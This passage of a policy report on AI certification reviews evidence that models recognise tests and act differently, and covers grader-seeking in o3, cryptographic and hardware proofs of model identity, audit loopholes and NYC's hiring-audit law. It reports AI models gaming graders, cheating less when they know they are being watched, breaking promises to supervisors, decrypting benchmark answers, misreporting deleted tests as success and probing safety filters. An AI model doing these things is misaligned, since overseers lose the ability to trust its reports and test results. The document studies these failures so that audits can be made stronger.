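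### What laboratories and outside testers measured in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the model simulated jobs in AI research to see whether it would sabotage safety work. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of these runs, a low rate that the institute attributes mainly to new methods for making the scenarios realistic. But when testers showed it real data beside a synthetic imitation and asked which was real, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7, from April.

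Counting mentions would therefore have made Opus 5 look much less able to recognise a test than it is. The count also varies between models, and nobody has explained why. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. In July, it reported that Opus 5 mentioned them less than the comparison models, and said it did not know why. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that two measures of mentions gave opposite results for that model.

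Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model does not mention, using software that translates the model's internal activity into short phrases. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules made it count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the software produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and left out the note. The translation could be wrong, but anyone can check that the note is missing.

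In a newer measurement, which covers whole audits, an AI judge reads these translations and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored at least 6 on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card barely estimates the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. The objection is sound, because a model that suspects a test might behave better, behave worse or pick an equally good alternative, and the 43% could include all of these.

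### Changing what the model can tell

Testers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing only the signs of a test and comparing the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports this comparison for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The model cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered an obvious opportunity to do so. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cheating fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

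A certifier who used only the labelled version would have reported a fifth as much cheating as was found in the unlabelled one. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. The added line may also have reminded the model to behave well, regardless of whether it inferred that it was being tested. On a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

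Without changing a model's instructions, testers with access to its internals can suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. One explanation is that Opus 4.6 is less safe in real use than in tests. Another is that considering whether a request is a test helps the model detect misuse, in real use as well as in tests. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a certifier could investigate by comparing the model's responses in tests with its responses to real attempts at misuse.

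A model may behave worse when it recognises a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle. A certifier could fail a system that would have behaved well with real users. Recognition can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

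| Model | What testers measured | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models | Telling test transcripts from real ones when asked | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 | Recognition |
| Claude Opus 5 | Telling real data from an imitation when asked | 95% correct | Recognition |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mentioning a possible test unprompted | 9.8% of runs | Mentions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% of transcripts | Possible influence, but not its direction |
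| Claude Opus 4.6 | Behaviour after testers suppressed internal signs of awareness | Modestly more cooperation with misuse | An effect on behaviour |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating without and with a line announcing a benchmark | 34% and 7% | An effect on behaviour |

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to treat tests differently. In this form of training, software called a grader scores the model's attempts, and behaviour that scores well is strengthened. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users want, but it may instead learn to do what the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what users want.

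Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them:

1. The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
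2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code. If each copy uses the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions, but the model might have recognised that as a test. Using two opposite sets also rules out the innocent explanation that the model adopts the grader's style because it assumes users like it too.

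They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more often with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

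The most worrying result concerns honesty in a task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
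|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. A certifier who rewarded honesty could still have seen the late version keep its promise 91% of the time and concluded that it was the more honest of the two.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but for a model trained to please users it failed on three of four sets of tasks. The results for o3 come from one training run and mostly from short, simple tasks, and they do not describe the version OpenAI released. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method work, so if a certifier used it on a new model and found nothing,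 the method might have failed. The certifier would also need the company's permission to retrain copies of its model.

### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. For the medical chatbot, the certifier could start from messages that patients have agreed to share, keep their spelling mistakes and digressions, and change only the details that identify someone. Realism seems to reduce how often models mention a test, as the UK AI Security Institute found, but Opus 5 could still identify most imitations when asked. Picking the real conversation from a pair is easier than judging a single one, so the 95% does not mean that the model would notice 95% of realistic tests unprompted.

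Some tests cannot be made to look like ordinary use. The institute notes that its sabotage scenarios involve higher stakes than most real work, which helps models recognise them as tests. Making tests realistic is therefore more promising when the scenario is a heart attack, which real patients do report to chatbots, than when it is a chance to sabotage a laboratory's safety research.

### Comparison with monitored real use

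Studying behaviour in real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the evaluator Transluce. In about 2% of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for instance by claiming to have converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. A certifier could apply the same definition to test sessions. If it found a rate of only 0.2%, the tests would be understating how often agents do this in real use, though the cause might be easier tasks rather than the agent recognising the test.

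The two rates can be compared only if they use the same unit. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). One session can contain hundreds of completions, so this figure cannot be compared directly with Zhang's 2%. Monitoring can also miss dangerous behaviour, and it detects such behaviour only after it has happened. Before a public release, a certifier can get some of the same evidence from trials with a limited group of users.

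### Examining internal representations

A certifier with access to the model's internals can check for recognition without asking the model anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it. To find that out, the certifier has to suppress the relevant activity and repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

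A commercial model is harder to test, because nobody planted the behaviour or knows the right answer in advance. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested may also be incomplete. In Opus 4.6, suppression made the model mention tests less but had little effect on awareness that the model didn't mention. If suppression doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may be consistent or the suppression may have failed. The AI judges that read the evidence also often belong to the same family as the model, so they may share its blind spots, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues.

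All of this requires white-box access, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that tests for deception increasingly need it. *igor ivanov's shortform* reports that when Apollo tested Opus 4.6 before release, the model recognised the tests so often that Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

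### Discounting the result

If a certifier can't rule out that recognising the test changed a model's behaviour, it should estimate how much this lowers confidence in the result. Laboratories and evaluators already give general warnings. The UK AI Security Institute asks readers to interpret its sabotage results cautiously because of evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A hospital can't do much with a general warning, but a numerical estimate of the lost confidence would help.

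One way to calculate it is to assume the worst, that the model never fails when it takes a conversation for a test. Only the conversations it does not recognise then provide evidence about real use. If the certifier runs n tests without a failure and the model recognises a share r of them, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

p ≈ 3 ÷ [(1 − r) × n].

If the model recognises none of the tests, 300 tests without a failure support the claim that its failure rate is below about 1%. If it recognises half of them, the limit rises to 2%. If it recognises 95%, only 15 tests count and the limit is nearly 20%, so the certifier would need about 6,000 tests to support the original claim. The true failure rate may be much lower, since many models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised tests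 are typical, and nobody can yet measure r, the share of tests recognised, precisely. Counting how often the model mentions being tested probably underestimates r, and asking it directly probably overestimates it, so the certifier should report the limit for both estimates.

A certifier can use evidence about behaviour instead of assuming the worst case. It can run the same tests with and without obvious signs that they are tests, publish both failure rates and apply the pass mark to the worse one. On peralice's task, Fable 5.2 would be judged on its 34% failure rate, not the 7% one. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities need similar caution, because a model could deliberately underperform.

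The discount should not depend only on whether a model says that it might be in a test. If it did, a developer could train the model to stop saying so, and the certifier would lose a useful warning without getting a more consistent model. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, wants policymakers to ensure that humans can still read models' reasoning. A scheme would do better to reward models for following Anthropic's guidance for Claude, under which the model may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences could be real.

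## Using cryptographic and hardware proofs in an audit

Even a realistic test applies only to the model the certifier tested. The maker of the medical chatbot could have a careful model certified and then serve patients a cheaper one. An outside evaluator ordinarily cannot confirm that the served model is the certified one, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The certifier could keep a copy of the tested model for comparison, but companies resist this because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying. Cryptographic proofs and protected chips let a certifier check some facts about a model without seeing it.

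### Committing to a model

A commitment is a digital fingerprint that works like a sealed envelope. The company feeds its model m and a long random number ρ into a public function and publishes the short result:

c = Commit(m; ρ).

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that the commitment function needs. It must be hiding, so that the commitment c reveals nothing about the model, and binding, so that the company cannot feasibly find a second model that fits the same c. If LMArena had required commitments, the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta submitted could not have matched the commitment for the public one.

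A commitment proves only that the company has fixed its choice of model. The model could still be dangerous or never be used. The auditor needs to trust the mathematics and whoever publishes the commitment, but not the company. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) argues that a public registry should publish it, because an operator that supplies the reference values for its own server can choose favorable ones. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment.

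What the company commits to also matters, because the same weights can behave differently with other standing instructions, a shorter memory of the conversation or less time to reason. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists such changes among the ways a provider can save money unnoticed, and proposes a single commitment covering the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. If the medical chatbot's commitment covered only its weights, the company could delete the instruction to ask about chest pain and the commitment would still match.

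### Proving a fact about a hidden model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can prove a statement about the committed model while keeping the model secret. An honest company can always convince the auditor of a true statement, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of proving a false one. A certification scheme can use such proofs at two points:

- During the audit, the company proves that the committed model gives the right answer in, say, 99% of the auditor's test cases.
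- After certification, the company proves that the committed model produced a particular reply to a particular user.

The proof about the reply connects the certificate to what users receive. The user still has to trust the published commitment and the software that checks the proof. In Solberg's system, the user also needs the full text that went into the model, including any hidden instructions. The user supplies a fresh random number that fixes the model's random choices, so that the company can't generate several replies and send the one it prefers.

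Existing systems can prove that a single run of the model was computed correctly, but they don't cover the rest of the service, according to Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026). If a medical chatbot looks up drug interactions in a database, a dishonest provider could invent the database's answer, and the proof for the chatbot's reply would still be valid.

The proof software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, comes with a computer-checked security proof. But the paper, the checked protocol and the working code are separate, and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that all three agree. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code that the verification did not cover. FlashProve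 includes a slow reference checker as well as a fast one for daily use, so a certifier can run a sample of proofs through both.

### What proofs cost for large models

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active at a time |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
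| Size of a proof | 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Sable's proofs reveal information about a model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

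Proving the results of an audit is affordable. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 2,000 test conversations of that length would cost about $130. FlashProve could process 2,000 shorter, 1,024-token conversations in about five hours on one GPU. Making the commitment is also manageable, since FlashProve took 39 minutes to make one that covers about 16 million requests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

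Proving every reply sent to the public would be far more expensive, since each GPU that serves users would need roughly 72 more to produce the proofs. A scheme could instead require proofs for a random sample of replies that users have already received. If 5% of replies came from a substitute model, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the company's computing costs. The scheme would have to count an unexplained refusal to provide a proof as a failure, because otherwise the company could prove only the replies that came from the certified model.

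More fundamentally, these systems do not prove the calculation that commercial services normally run. Most services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove that version. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of one model chose a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time. FlashProve's version did so 6.8% or 9.4% of the time, depending on the text.

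If the two versions disagree on 6.8% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than one time in a thousand. Song therefore objects that an honest company running the ordinary version could be unable to prove its replies. The company can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to users, as Solberg requires, but the certifier must then test that version. The loss of quality may be small. On two other models, Sable's version scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

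Song's alternative leaves the company's service unchanged and proves that a random sample of its calculations was done correctly, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic shortcuts, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect much more than half of the computation. Lowering the share that a company could skip to 10% would make a proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at a relatively lenient setting, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

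Certifiers should read the details of such claims. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. Solberg also says that a reply can pass the check after the company has cut it short, which could mean that a patient never sees the sentence telling them to call an ambulance. Some published speeds are estimates. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, labels its GPU times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as projections from measurements on even smaller models.

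### Hardware attestation

Trusting a chip takes much less computation than proving a calculation. Some processors hold a secret key that only the protected part of the chip can use. As the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software and signs the list of fingerprints with this key. The auditor then compares them with the fingerprints of the approved software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in 2025, in which a separate server releases secret keys to the machine only if the fingerprints match.

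Attestation shows that a genuine chip started the approved software. It identifies the model only if that software also hashes the weights and includes the hash in the signed report. The company could still show the auditor one attested machine and serve the public from others. To prevent this, the signed report should include a public encryption key whose private key only the attested machine holds. Users can then encrypt their messages with the public key so that no other machine can read them.

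The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip, which noze quotes, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protection. This matters in an audit because the company being audited often has the chip in its own building. Attestation is therefore stronger when an independent data centre owns the machines, or when inspectors can check them for tampering.

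A certifier can combine the two methods by requiring attestation for every reply and cryptographic proofs for a random sample. A company would then have to defeat both to be confident of hiding a substitute model.

### Detecting a substitute from its answers

If a company offers neither proofs nor attestation, the auditor can look for signs of a different model in the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts a smaller model, a version with less precise weights, a retrained version or a model from another family as a substitution. The certified company may not be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a routing service might switch models to save money, or an attacker might alter the reply on its way to the user.

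*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that uses only the returned text. The auditor runs a copy of the genuine model and calculates how likely it would have been to write each reply. The test focuses on providers that use a substitute model for only some replies, which saves money but is harder to detect. Honest providers may also run the same model with different software and settings, so an auditor who compares them all with a single reference installation may mistake these differences for fraud.

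The paper caps the test's false-alarm rate at 10% for any honest provider in its evaluation. This is good enough for deciding whom to investigate, but not who is guilty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers use substitutes and the test catches all of them. At the maximum false-alarm rate, it would also flag 95 of the 950 honest providers, so only about a third of those flagged would be guilty. The certifier should respond to an alarm by asking for logs or a cryptographic proof.

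The method also requires the genuine model's weights, which customers of a private model do not have. An auditor with white-box access could run the comparison inside the company, as long as the replies came from ordinary users' accounts.

### A valid proof with a false conclusion

A certificate can be badly wrong even when the auditor has established beyond doubt that the tested model is the one in use. At the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Luck and colleagues showed that a company could certify a model as more than 99% accurate on the audit data when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same distribution. In similar experiments on fairness, models that showed almost no gap between groups in the audit showed almost the largest possible gap in use.

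The proof was valid, but it showed only that the committed model answered these particular cases correctly. The company had not faked the proof or switched models afterwards. The mistake was concluding that the model would do equally well on other cases. That conclusion requires the audit cases to be independent of the model, but the company had seen them before it committed and had forged its training data to suit them.

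This is a form of training on the test, and it is harder to notice because the auditor can see neither the model nor its training data. Requiring the company to also prove that it trained the model correctly would not help, since the training procedure was genuine and only the data were forged. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reliably detect the forgery either. The forgery worked even when the company knew only a small part of the audit data.

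Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier proposals for cryptographic audits and judged six at least partly vulnerable, some because they did not specify when the company would see the audit data. The main experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than chatbots. The results for neural networks are preliminary, but the error in reasoning is the same for any kind of model.

The repaired protocol changes the order of events:

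1. The company commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population that the certificate is meant to cover, and only then reveals them.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on those cases.

The auditor therefore needs a hidden audit set, as in the checks for altered answers. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of cases and δ a margin for chance. The model passes if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, or of failing one whose true rate is t or lower, is then at most

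2 × e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is less than 1 in 1,000. If the limit were 5%, a pass would show with high confidence that the true error rate was at most 9%.

That is too coarse for the heart attack test, where the limit is 1%. Distinguishing a miss rate of 1% from one of 1.5% with the same confidence takes about 600,000 cases under this general formula, but about 19,000 under a standard approximation that accounts for how rare the failures are. At Sable's price, proving the results would cost at most about $1,200, so collecting that many realistic cases would probably cost more.

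The repair does not work for every property. To certify that training protected people's privacy, the auditor needs evidence about the training data, which the company chooses. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, but leave the details to future work. The repair also cannot prevent a committed model from recognising a test and behaving better during it.

### Guarantees of robustness

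Some mathematical guarantees concern the model's resistance to attack. An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that people do not notice. Certified robustness calculates a distance r around a particular picture within which no change can alter the label. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and counts the resulting labels. The distance is then

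r = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the most common label appears, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, the distance is about 0.64.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such guarantees may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A guarantee that a label will not change does not show that the label is correct. A medical scan that the system wrongly labels healthy can have a large guaranteed distance, and so can a scan that an attacker has already altered. Publishing the distances can also help attackers, because they then know where not to search.

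The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture with colour values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255, the usual brightness step, would be almost invisible. But it would move the picture a distance of 1.52, well outside the guaranteed 0.64. The guarantee is also unlikely to cover rotating the picture. A hospital told only that the system is "guaranteed" might decide that it needs no other protection.

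The best argument for these guarantees is that a certified distance rules out every attack within it, including those nobody has thought of yet, while ordinary defences work only until someone invents a new attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect people to overestimate it. Their objection is mainly to how companies present the guarantee. A certifier that knows the correct labels for its test scans can help by reporting how many the system both labels correctly and protects to a stated distance. This would not show whether the label on a new patient's scan is correct.

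Clearer presentation does not help if attackers can make changes that the distance does not cover. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the certifier knows how far an input can vary, for instance because an engineer has measured the noise in a sensor. It would be much less useful for the medical chatbot. A guarantee might cover two mistyped letters, but patients can describe the same chest pain in many different ways.

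### Signed and timestamped evidence

Audit records can have similar protection against tampering. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes storing every test report, log and safety document with a timestamp and a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The certifier signs a certificate that contains a hash of the whole collection. If the company rewrote its risk assessment after an accident, the new version would not match the certificate.

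A trustworthy timestamp and a matching hash show that a file existed in its present form at a certain time, but not that its contents are true. Invented board minutes, like those Delve allegedly supplied, would still get a valid hash. Checking for the required evidence in this way confirms only that the right types of document are present, unaltered and consistent with one another, although Saparning says it prevents "paper compliance". Song similarly objects that signed receipts from an AI provider are only statements by the party under suspicion.

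Signatures don't show what a company left out, such as failed attempts at a safety test. The company might also have no record to sign. For example, Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, does not log requests by default, according to noze.

A scheme can reduce these problems by having someone other than the company create the evidence, as close to the event as possible. The certifier can run the tests itself and sign the results immediately. The scheme can also require the company to number its log entries and send each one to an outside party as it occurs, so that a later deletion leaves a gap. The certifier can then compare a random sample of entries with evidence the company does not control, such as users' own copies of their conversations.

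## Keeping, withdrawing and enforcing a certificate

Signed records show only what was true when the certifier made them. The medical chatbot might pass an honest test in March and be missing heart attacks by June because its maker kept changing it. A scheme therefore needs a way to withdraw certificates that are no longer true, and penalties that outweigh what a company gains by hiding a change.

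### How a true certificate becomes false

A certificate can become false in several ways:

- Weights: the company retrains the chatbot to sound warmer, and the new version is more reluctant to alarm people.
- Prompts: someone shortens the standing instructions to save money and deletes the line about chest pain.
- Tools: the company connects the chatbot to a booking system, and it starts offering next Tuesday's appointments to people who need an ambulance.
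- Uses: a hospital puts the chatbot, certified for adults, on its children's clinic website. The software is the same, but the certificate does not cover these patients.

A cryptographic commitment to the whole system would expose new weights, prompts or tools, but not a new use.

Small risks add up when updates are frequent. Suppose the company updates the chatbot every two weeks, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking the certified property. If nobody repairs the damage, the chance that the certificate is still true after n updates is 0.99ⁿ, which is 77% after one year, 46% after three and 35% after four.

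### When to check again

| Rule | Example | Average wait for the next check after a certificate becomes false | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | EU certificates for Annex III uses, up to four years | Up to two years | The system can change many times before the date |
| Yearly surveillance audit | ISO/IEC 42001 | Six months | The audit samples the company's management, not the chatbot's answers |
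| Quarterly retest | AIUC-1 | Six to seven weeks | The company may know when a test is due |
| Re-assessment after a substantial modification | EU AI Act | Short, if the company reports the change | The company judges first whether the change is substantial |
| Conclusions that lapse | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | As long as it takes to notice that an assumption has failed | Someone has to monitor the assumptions |

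Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III and five years for AI in Annex I products. The notified body can renew it after a re-assessment. For most Annex III uses, providers assess themselves, so they have no certificate to expire and need a new assessment only after a substantial modification.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year to examine part of the management system, and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires. The company must also report major changes, such as new owners or reorganised management. It does not necessarily have to report a new version of the chatbot, so the certificate can remain accurate even if the chatbot gets worse.

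Quarterly retests find problems sooner, but a company that knows the date could restore the certified version for the test and replace it afterwards. Surprise tests are a better check. If the company served an uncertified version on 80% of days, four tests on random days would have a 99.8% chance of falling on at least one of them.

The AI Act requires a new assessment whenever a system is substantially modified, without waiting for a set date. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. This spares companies from repeating an assessment for every routine update, but it gives them a reason to describe planned changes as broadly as possible.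 A certifier can prevent this by approving planned changes only within limits, for example by allowing monthly retraining on condition that the miss rate stays below 1% on fresh test cases.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions come with explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The medical chatbot's certificate might be valid only while the chatbot's weights, instructions and tools match their published fingerprints and at least 95% of its users are adults. Because different parts of a company change at different speeds, the proposal combines periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour and configuration.

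This is the most accurate of the five rules because it ties the certificate to the facts that made it true, but it is also the hardest to run. If the company alone measures the age of its users, it can report whatever keeps the certificate valid. A timid certifier could list so many assumptions that it is never held responsible for a mistake. Automatic lapse can also make a system less safe, because a company that discovers a security flaw might delay the repair to avoid losing its certificate. A scheme could let the company install an emergency repair at once, mark the certificate "provisional" and require a retest within, say, 14 days.

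### Splitting a large change into small ones

A company can avoid re-assessment by splitting a large change into small updates. Suppose a scheme requires re-assessment when an update raises the chatbot's miss rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.2 points would raise the rate from 1% to 3% without triggering one. Ordinary cost-cutting could produce the same result even if the company didn't intend it.

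A cumulative threshold compares each new version with the version that the certifier examined, rather than with the previous one. If m₀ is the certified version's miss rate and m_t is the current version's, the company must return to the certifier when

m_t − m₀ > 0.5 percentage points.

In the example, the third update crosses this line. Cumulative change is also easier to measure than the change from a single update. With 2,000 test conversations per version, chance typically moves the difference between two versions by about 0.3 points, enough to hide a single step of 0.2. Chance might also hide the cumulative change at the third update, but it would be very unlikely to hide it at the tenth.

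Some changes can't be measured by a single number, so a scheme can give them points. A reworded instruction might count for 1, a new tool for 3 and retraining for 5, with a re-assessment due when the total reaches 10. The points would be crude, and some companies would have to repeat tests after harmless edits. The total should return to zero only after a full re-assessment. Otherwise a company could reset it with a quick review after every few changes and never reach the threshold.

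### Suspending and withdrawing

A hospital that relies on the chatbot may be unable to switch it off immediately, so a certifier needs milder options than withdrawal. Under the AI Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer compliant must restrict, suspend or withdraw the system's certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal. For management system certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, a suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

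A certifier may hesitate to withdraw a certificate because it could lose the client and because a withdrawal can suggest that its first examination was poor. The company may also apply to another certifier. The AI Act makes this harder by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City has been enforcing an AI audit law for longer than anywhere else, but its enforcement has mostly been weak. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software used in hiring and promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays.

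According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The auditor must be independent, and calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

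impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 29% of women for an interview, the ratio for women is 0.29 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

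Under New York City's AI hiring law, employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that says it weighs the software's score and an interview equally therefore needs no audit, while a competitor using the same software may need one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

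### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the companies that comply but cannot tell how many are required to. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.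 The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate could differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The posted results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. The reports also omitted 20% of the ratios, as the rules allow when a group is too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

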